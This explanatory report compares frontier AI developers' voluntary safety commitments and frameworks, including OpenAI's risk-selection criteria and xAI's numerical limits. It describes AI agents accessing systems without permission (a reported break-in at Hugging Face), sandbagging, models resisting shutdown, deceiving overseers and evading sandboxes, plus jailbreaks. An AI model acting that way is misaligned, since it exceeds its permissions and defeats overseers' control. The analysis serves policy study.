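# Narrow and comprehensive voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI developers

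## What frontier AI developers have promised

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and others include Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea and Z.ai in China. Since 2023 these companies have made public promises about safety that no law required, known as voluntary commitments. Some are government-brokered statements that many companies signed jointly. Others are documents that a company writes for itself. The most important of these is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the developer will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon.

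The promises differ greatly in how much they cover. A narrow commitment covers a few named risks or measures, while a comprehensive one covers many risks and practices across training, the company's internal use of its models, public release and company governance. Developers have made many commitments of both kinds, and it is not obvious which kind makes a developer behave more safely.

### From the White House to Seoul

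On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

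Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It is hard to say what some of these companies committed to, because where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. Palantir and Salesforce were not known for training such models.

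The central commitments also had gaps. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies had agreed to red-team their models but not on how the results should affect release decisions. For instance, nobody had to brief senior managers before a launch. The companies also did not agree on when to release model weights for anyone to download, and Meta and most of the others differed on this in practice.

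Frontier safety frameworks set out how a company will act on its test results. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A company tests its model, compares the result with the threshold, and applies the safeguards it has assigned to that level.

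In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments turned this practice of three companies into a joint promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers signed at a summit in Seoul. The signatories affirmed all eight White House items, almost word for word, as current best practice. Unlike the White House text, the commitments also called for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless mitigated, explain how the company chose them, describe the safeguards that would keep risk below them, and set out what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back under the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

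That last undertaking is strong, but the companies kept considerable discretion. They set their own thresholds and may change their approach if they publicly explain why. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. The Seoul text provides no penalty for a company that signs but publishes nothing.

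### Who signed and who published

The list of signatories grew to twenty in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) carries an update dated February 7, 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the new signatories were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Two more had published documents that fall short of one. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated running list, records the remaining six as having published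 no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai.

The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers only some of these companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers twice a year. The index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, and still lists Mistral and Z.ai as signatories without a published framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed. For 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, METR's list remains the best record, though it could be missing a recent publication. The count therefore stands at twelve out of twenty, with some uncertainty.

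Z.ai is one of those borderline cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a grading sheet from November, recorded Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. The institute's later entry is safer to rely on, since it matches METR's list and recommends that Z.ai publish a full framework.

Mistral's absence is more striking because it signed in the first round and was almost sixteen months past the deadline when the institute stopped collecting evidence. After finishing last in the 2026 index, the company told AFP, in Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, that the grading penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers download, adjust and fit with their own safety controls. It added that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The complaint about grading may be fair, but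 it does not explain the missing document, which Mistral had promised whatever its release strategy.

On October 6, 2026, Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, which it says ranks among the top five models worldwide on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. It plans to release the weights by the end of the month, and is first red-teaming the model with cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities. Red-teaming is one of the practices that the Seoul signatories endorsed, but it does not replace a threshold set in advance. Such a threshold is especially important for this model because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

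Publishing a framework does not by itself meet the Seoul terms. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks; those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. The Seoul text allows a company to define its thresholds by other means, such as estimates of risk or the setting in which people use the model, so these three are not clearly in breach. Still, a count of published frameworks includes quite different documents. Companies also keep revising them. METR has catalogued nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so publication is no longer purely voluntary for them.

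### Breadth and precision

These promises differ in breadth, which is how much they cover, and in precision, which is how fully they state what evidence would show that the company kept or broke its word. The two properties vary separately, though people who compare the promises often confuse them. The number of risks a commitment lists doesn't show whether it sets exact limits or only states good intentions.

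Microsoft's and xAI's frameworks are similarly narrow, but they assess risk differently. Microsoft tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. It sorts models into risk levels using qualitative descriptions, which it argues stay flexible while the science is young. xAI covers two categories, malicious use and loss of control, and relies heavily on scores from standard tests, or benchmarks. An outsider with the test results could check xAI's limit by comparing numbers, but checking Microsoft's classification would take judgement.

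A narrow commitment can be even looser. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers and several Indian companies endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a voluntary agreement with two core pledges, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the first as advancing real-world use of AI through anonymised and aggregated insights, according to LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reported that this usage data should inform policy on jobs, among other issues. The second pledge concerns evaluating models in many languages and contexts. Fortune classed both under safety, although neither, as reported, deals with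 the severe risks central to the Seoul text. Under the minister's wording, a company could share one modest set of usage statistics and claim to have kept the first pledge, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

Of the broad commitments, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to being precise. It is only borderline voluntary, because companies choose whether to sign but do so to show that they comply with duties the AI Act already imposes. Its Safety and Security chapter covers risks throughout a model's lifecycle, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also base go/no-go decisions on whether the risk is acceptable, and document who is responsible for what at every level of the organisation,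 under measures reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). A reviewer can ask to see the tiers, the decision and the list of responsible people, but each company sets its own tiers, which limits the Code's precision. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has declined to sign.

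The White House pledge of 2023 is broad and, taken as a whole, vague, but its items vary in how specific they are. For example, a company either runs a reward programme for people who report flaws or it does not, whereas no evidence could show that a developer had failed to help with society's greatest challenges.

| | More precise | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Numerical benchmark limits in xAI's Risk Management Framework | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (February 2026) |
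| **Broad** | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | White House voluntary commitments (July 2023) |

A company can set a precise, testable limit without committing to any consequence for crossing it. xAI's framework describes its thresholds and procedures as ones the company "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects a breach of the thresholds to a decision about release. Such a limit is still somewhat useful because outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it, but they can't tell what the company will do next.

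### What a scope can limit

A developer can limit a commitment to certain models, stages, practices or risks, so a commitment that is broad in one respect may be narrow in another.

The choice of which models to cover is the easiest to overlook. The White House text covers models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", whose examples include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the text covers nearly every leading model released since then, but if the frontier moves with each release, a company slightly behind the leader has promised nothing about its newest model. The Seoul signatories used a wider definition that includes general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

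The Seoul text requires risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It does not expressly mention a company's internal use of a model before release. Companies' own frameworks treat these stages differently. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches its "High" threshold, but requires them during development only at the "Critical" threshold. In METR's comparison, Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, while Magic and Nvidia do the reverse.

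The twelve frameworks share a vocabulary, but their commitments vary. All twelve include safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, and eleven address the security of model weights. Only seven commit the company to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This omission matters because a threshold offers little protection if a half-hearted test underestimates the model's abilities.

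The frameworks differ in the risks they cover. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research appear most often in the frameworks METR compared. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, though the company has since added provisions on loss of control. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, instead listed malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

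## How a company chooses which risks to cover

Frontier safety frameworks list different risks partly because companies select them in different ways. OpenAI has published an explicit rule for selecting them, so outsiders can follow each step and see how much of the choice depends on judgement.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's frontier safety framework, describes how OpenAI chooses which risks to cover. The company starts with a broad review of what advanced models might make possible, drawing on its own research and, where it sees fit, on academics, subject experts, industry bodies and the US government. If the review finds a real risk of severe harm, the company decides whether to track the capability behind it. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in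 economic damage.

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who or what would cause the harm and how, ends in severe harm as defined above.
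4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost, using tools that do not depend on frontier AI, such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could stop it once the outcome had occurred.

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so doubt about any one of them is enough to keep it off the list. Three capabilities passed in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. OpenAI sets capability thresholds for each of these tracked categories. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee appointed by OpenAI's leadership, approves the threat models behind those thresholds. OpenAI may consult outsiders about which risks to track but does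 not need their agreement.

Some capabilities could contribute to severe harm without meeting all the criteria. OpenAI can place these in research categories, of which there are five:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or underperforming on safety tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown
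- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving its overseers
- nuclear and radiological weapons

For its research categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It sets no thresholds for these categories, though they can affect how it handles a tracked category. For example, if a model is highly capable in cybersecurity and also shows long-range autonomy, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on safeguards against the model misbehaving. The company plans to review the whole framework at least once a year, but it has no deadline for moving a research category onto the tracked list.

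### Why nuclear weapons and persuasion left the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In 2025 the company kept the self-improvement part of model autonomy on the tracked list and moved the rest to the research categories because the threat models for those risks were not mature enough.

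Nuclear weapons show that the measurability criterion can matter even when a risk is clearly severe. The expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, which affect how plausible the risk is. OpenAI therefore made nuclear and radiological capabilities a research category, and it still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons.

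In 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded persuasion on four levels, from text about as persuasive as a low-quality article to content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, arguing that many persuasion risks need solutions across systems or society and did not fit its criteria. It did not say which criterion they failed, but its explanation suggests they did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

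Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, the company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards. A model as persuasive as what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent" would have scored "high", so safeguards would have had to lower its score before release. Since April 2025, no persuasion result has been able to block a release under the framework. Investigations into real influence operations may well catch more manipulation than a laboratory score would, but they do not set a point at which OpenAI must hold back a model.

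OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework, announced in May 2026, explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

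The wider coverage did not bring more precision. The public 2026 document sets no risk tiers for manipulation, although it sets three for each of the other three areas and OpenAI published four levels of persuasive ability in 2023. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. The document only summarises the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU Code, so the full version may contain more.

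### How other companies draw up their lists

Meta first chose a set of catastrophic outcomes for its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, then used threat modelling to develop scenarios that could lead to each one. One example that METR reproduces is the outcome of highly skilled actors acquiring high-impact biological weapons with capabilities equivalent to known agents. In one scenario that could lead to this outcome, a well-resourced group obtains such an agent and scales up production. Meta set its thresholds according to how far a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario.

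OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria, and OpenAI's "net new" is much like Meta's "uniquely enable". But the two companies order the steps differently. Meta can list an outcome before anyone has a good test for it, whereas OpenAI must be able to build or find a test before it will track a capability.

The current version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still starts from outcomes and threat scenarios. Meta has added loss of control to the risks it covers. For this risk, it now evaluates how models perform with greater autonomy and whether the controls on them work (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026).

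Meta also tests for harms that are not on its list. Before releasing its Muse Spark model, it checked for child safety violations, violence and ideological bias. However, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* places broader content safety outside the catastrophic risks that Meta's framework governs. A company with a short list can therefore still run a large testing programme, but Meta's published rule for managing catastrophic risk applies only to the listed risks.

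In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for each. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both focus on severe harm, but only Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation in its main framework.

Cohere and Nvidia cover more than catastrophic risks. METR notes that both emphasise risks specific to particular domains, and Nvidia varies its risk categories with a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. Cohere's list omits autonomy and radiological weapons. Its priorities fit its business customers, who are more likely to encounter insecure code than a weapons programme. Most of the harms it lists, such as malware, existed before frontier AI, so they would probably not meet OpenAI's net-new criterion.

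The table below groups the risks in the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, and includes Meta's later addition. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since that comparison, so its entries may be out of date.

| Risk area | Companies that name it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | All except Naver; Cohere names malware and insecure code |
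| Automated AI research | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control, misalignment or advanced autonomy | Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI; OpenAI in its legal framework |
| Manipulation | Google DeepMind, Nvidia; OpenAI in its legal framework |
| Discrimination | Cohere, Nvidia |

In METR's grouping, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered two to four risk areas, and Google DeepMind's covered five. The count is only a rough guide to breadth. For example, xAI's single category of malicious use includes both biological and cyber weapons, which most other companies list separately.

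Nearly every company names biological and cyber risks. This is some evidence that these risks deserve priority, but the companies did not reach their lists independently. They read one another's frameworks, and OpenAI credits Meta and Anthropic for parts of its own.

### Risks that no company has listed

All these methods depend on somebody having thought of the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the same twelve companies prepare for risks that nobody has thought of yet. The study, conducted for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, found that the frameworks tend to focus on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. One way to look for such risks is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers search for any dangerous behaviour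 instead of working through a list.

The median score for risk identification overall, including known risks and how they lead to harm, was 16%. A company that combined the best practices already present among the twelve would have scored 47%, so closing much of the gap does not require new science. But these scores reflect written commitments, and a company may search for new risks without having promised to.

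In 2023 OpenAI described its list of tracked risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to continually running a process to find "unknown unknowns". In the 2025 version of its framework, it promises instead to review the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information. OpenAI starts choosing risks with a broad review, which could serve the same purpose, but the newer wording does not clearly require anyone to search for unknown risks. The change log for the 2025 version lists twelve changes but not this one.

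A company can assess a short list of named risks and also search for others. The example framework in METR (2025) names four risks to assess, then adds a step to identify any others that arise from a particular model's capabilities. This step would be especially useful alongside OpenAI's criteria, because a newly discovered risk is unlikely to have a good test.

### Persuasion and unauthorised access as test cases

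Persuasion is a useful test of how much room the five criteria leave for judgement, because OpenAI has already ruled on it. Another is unauthorised access by a company's own agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and they may enter computers they have no permission to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has not published an assessment of either risk against each criterion, but its definitions are clear enough to attempt one.

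| Criterion | Persuasion | Unauthorised access by the company's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes for influencing an election; the path from there to mass death or huge losses is longer | Yes, if an agent could reach critical systems |
| Measurable | Partly: experiments can measure changes in individual views, but not effects on a whole country | Partly: tests can measure hacking skill, but it is harder to tell whether an agent will use it unasked |
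| Severe | Probably not, if only deaths and economic damage count | Not for an ordinary break-in, but possibly for an attack on infrastructure |
| Net new | Yes, if very cheap mass persuasion counts as new; no, if it is only more propaganda | Yes, if the AI system is the attacker; no, if the outcome is simply a hacked company |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Unclear: opinions shift slowly, but some political decisions are irreversible | Depends on what the agent steals, copies or damages |

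Researchers can measure how much a model persuades individuals by asking people for their views before and after a conversation with it. They can then compare the change with the effect of a newspaper op-ed, one of OpenAI's reference points for "medium" persuasion in 2023. They cannot easily find out whether the model would sway a country, because that also depends on how many people the content reaches and whether they trust its source. OpenAI's measurability criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Persuasion meets it if changes in individual opinion are a close enough indicator, but not if a test must predict national effects.

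OpenAI seems to have applied its criteria more leniently to self-improvement than to persuasion. It tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration of AI research could have consequences that it calls "hard-to-predict". Tests of research ability can show that this acceleration is approaching, but they do not measure the deaths or economic damage that might follow. OpenAI may still be right to track self-improvement, because it could weaken human control over AI systems in general. But an equally lenient reading of the plausibility and measurability criteria would have strengthened the case for tracking persuasion.

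Persuasion would still have to meet the severity criterion, and whether it does depends largely on how severe harm is defined. Under the Preparedness Framework, a stolen election counts as a severe harm only if it leads to deaths or losses on the required scale. Yet OpenAI expressly includes election interference among the manipulation risks in its legal framework. This change in definition is enough to bring the risk into scope, even if the model's persuasive ability stays the same.

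Whether unauthorised access is covered depends more on how OpenAI describes the risk. Hacking ability falls under cybersecurity, which OpenAI already tracks, but a tendency to act without permission falls under long-range autonomy or undermining safeguards, which are only research categories. In 2025, OpenAI warned that a model combining cyber skill with long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring, and so weaken the company's ability to manage every other risk. It therefore called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment at the "High" cyber threshold. This wording does not obviously cover a test or a training run.

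That gap mattered in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the Hugging Face incident, acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools, and that it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools, and safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It is impossible to know whether a separate tracked category for unauthorised behaviour would have prevented the incident, but it would have required OpenAI to define a threshold for this behaviour and plan safeguards in advance.

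### The case for and against a short list

The best reason to keep the list short is that serious testing takes a lot of work. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for including a risk so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their magnitude. Specialists had to develop its biological evaluations, which cover five stages from the idea for a weapon to its release. In 2023 the company argued that separate categories let it use experts in each field and choose safeguards that disrupt other uses of the model less. A company that tried to test for dozens of risks this thoroughly might end up with superficial tests for most of them.

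A short list of risks also makes the company's duties clearer. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Staff could point to a named category, a threshold and a duty. If an evaluation had instead found that Astra was extraordinarily persuasive, the Preparedness Framework would have required no comparable response.

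The main objection to choosing risks by how measurable they are is that a risk can be both dangerous and hard to measure. It is easier to test whether a model can exploit a software flaw than whether it will behave well when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. If a company focuses mainly on risks with good tests, those tests will improve while other risks remain poorly understood. OpenAI's research categories are a sensible response to this problem, but without deadlines or thresholds, a serious risk could stay in them for years.

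The criteria also make companies less likely to cover harms that build up slowly, such as declining trust in elections, because these are neither immediate nor clearly impossible to remedy. Separate categories are poorly suited to risks that arise in combination. Unauthorised access by agents, for example, combines cyber skill, autonomy and a tendency to ignore limits. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its categories were likely to interact.

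A company can reasonably require a usable test before it sets a numerical threshold, since a number that measures the wrong thing could give false reassurance. But the lack of a test is a poor reason to require no safeguards. OpenAI already accepts this within its tracked categories, where it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. The company could extend the same caution to its research categories by requiring basic safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, whenever a severe risk is plausible and nobody can yet measure it well.

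## How indicators and thresholds trigger safeguards

Listing a risk commits a company to very little by itself. The company also has to settle in advance which test result would require which safeguard, and what it will do if that safeguard isn't ready. Stelling and colleagues took their standard for this from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. It works as a chain:

1. Risk tolerance: the most risk the company will accept, as a probability and severity of harm.
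2. Risk model: the steps by which an AI model could lead to that harm.
3. Risk indicator: a measurable stand-in for the level of the risk, such as a score on a dangerous-capability test.
4. Capability threshold: the level of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.
5. Required safeguard: the protection that the company has assigned to that level.
6. Control indicator: a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguard works, with a minimum of its own.
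7. Pause: if the safeguard falls short of its minimum, the company stops development or deployment until it has a better one.

The two indicators form an if-then rule. If the dangerous-capability score reaches its threshold, the safeguard's score must reach a corresponding threshold, and the company should use its risk model to explain why that keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance. In an invented example, a company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and its risk model puts the chance at 1 in 100 without safeguards. The safeguards must then cut the risk by a factor of 100, for instance by stopping 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed. A filter that stopped only 95 would leave a 1 in 2,000 chance per year, which exceeds the company's tolerance.

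In practice, companies rarely start from a risk tolerance. All twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining one. Without a defined tolerance, a company decides how much risk is acceptable by choosing its safeguards, and outsiders have no fixed standard for judging those safeguards or noticing if they are later weakened. On risk analysis and evaluation overall, the median company scored 17%, and a company that combined its peers' best practices would have scored only 39%. That combined score was the lowest of the study's four areas, perhaps because researchers are still developing the methods needed.

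### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two thresholds for each capability the company tracks. A model reaches "High" if its abilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats, in a way that the tools of 2021 could not | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish through connected equipment, with no human involved |
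| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

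Biological weapons illustrate how a model moves through the chain. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't state what probability of it would be tolerable, promising only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In its scenario for the High level, a non-state attacker with limited training uses the AI model to create a known biological agent. OpenAI tests whether the model can help at each stage of that work, for example by troubleshooting a laboratory process.

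OpenAI uses automated tests as risk indicators. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would make it look less capable than it is. They also use its most powerful settings and the best supporting software available. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal committee for these decisions.

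When a model reaches an indicative threshold, the committee weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, and decides whether the model has crossed the real threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by biologists. This discretion lets the committee correct a misleading score, but it also means that outsiders can't predict the decision from the score alone.

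If the committee finds that the model has reached High, OpenAI works out how someone could plausibly cause the harm once the model is available. For each route, it chooses a safeguard, a way to measure how well the safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold", the minimum for the control indicator. OpenAI might train the model to refuse, monitor for users who get past the refusals, or give access only to people it trusts. A Safeguards Report then estimates the remaining risk. The committee can recommend release, more testing of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

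OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until the safeguards are sufficient. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Self-improvement is an exception at High, since the only safeguard the framework assigns to it is stronger security.

The weakest part of OpenAI's chain is the control indicator. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and tests but says they are not a definitive checklist, and it selects efficacy thresholds for each deployment. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the forum LessWrong, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. This criticism is fair, because an outsider can read what a High model can do but not how often its safeguards may fail.

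### xAI's numerical limits

xAI's 2025 framework is the most literal case of a commitment built on named measures and numerical limits. The limits changed considerably between versions. xAI (2025) published a draft in February that applied only to future models not yet in development. Most of its limits were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology skills. xAI planned to release an updated version within three months, but took six.

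The finished framework, dated August 20 (xAI, 2025), set two firm limits. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI kept both limits in a December revision (xAI, 2025), which it said complied with California's new law. Neither limit appears in the version that took effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026).

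| Version | Answer rate on restricted queries | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | None | Placeholder, "e.g. <50%" | Placeholders for six capability benchmarks and four measures of a model's values |
| August 2025 | Below 1 in 20 | Below 1 in 2 | None, though xAI planned more |
| December 2025 | Below 1 in 20 | Below 1 in 2 | None, though xAI planned more |
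| June 2026 (current) | None | None | Risk tiers and safety margins, without published numbers |

xAI's 2025 framework set two limits, one on a control indicator and one on a risk indicator. The control indicator was the answer rate, which measures how reliably the model and its filters refuse. The risk indicator was MASK, which xAI used for loss of control on the theory that a deceptive model is harder to control. The framework also listed benchmarks for dangerous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks, but set no limits on the scores. It therefore had no numerical capability threshold, and it did not require a lower answer rate as the model became better at biology.

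That omission matters because the same refusal rate can be adequate for one model and dangerous for another. If a model answered each restricted query with an independent 5% chance, somebody who tried 20 times would get at least one answer about 64% of the time. The answer might be harmless from a weak model, but not from one that could guide a novice through a difficult procedure. (Real answers are not independent. A model may refuse one topic every time and answer another every time, which an average also conceals.)

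For cyberattacks, xAI stated its condition in words rather than as a number. In 2025 it relied on its basic refusal policy because its models performed below a human professional on realistic offensive tasks in outside assessments. The 2026 version omits this reassurance, describes frontier models as already able to give attackers meaningful help, and adds filters, monitoring and training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.

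xAI called its 2025 limits "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment, but left itself a way around them. The August text allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. The LessWrong essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also noted that xAI had not disclosed whether it met the 1-in-20 limit. On MASK, xAI dismissed concerns about the results of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, because it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The limit contained no such exception.

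The current version of xAI's framework is broader, with manipulation now among its four main risks, and firmer about consequences. xAI will proceed with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it requires evaluation before public release. But xAI bases this judgement on unpublished tiers and the evidence as a whole, so outsiders can no longer compare an evaluation result with a published limit. The EU Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, requires measurable tiers, so xAI may have numbers that it does not publish.

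xAI continues to measure refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, covers the model's response rate to harmful queries, including when testers add jailbreaks. It reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even under attack. The jailbreaks in this test were single messages, however, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who builds up a request over a long conversation.

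### How a small test can pass an unsafe model

A company can only estimate whether a model meets a numerical limit on unsafe answers, because it measures the rate on a sample of prompts. A small sample can make the model appear safer than it is.

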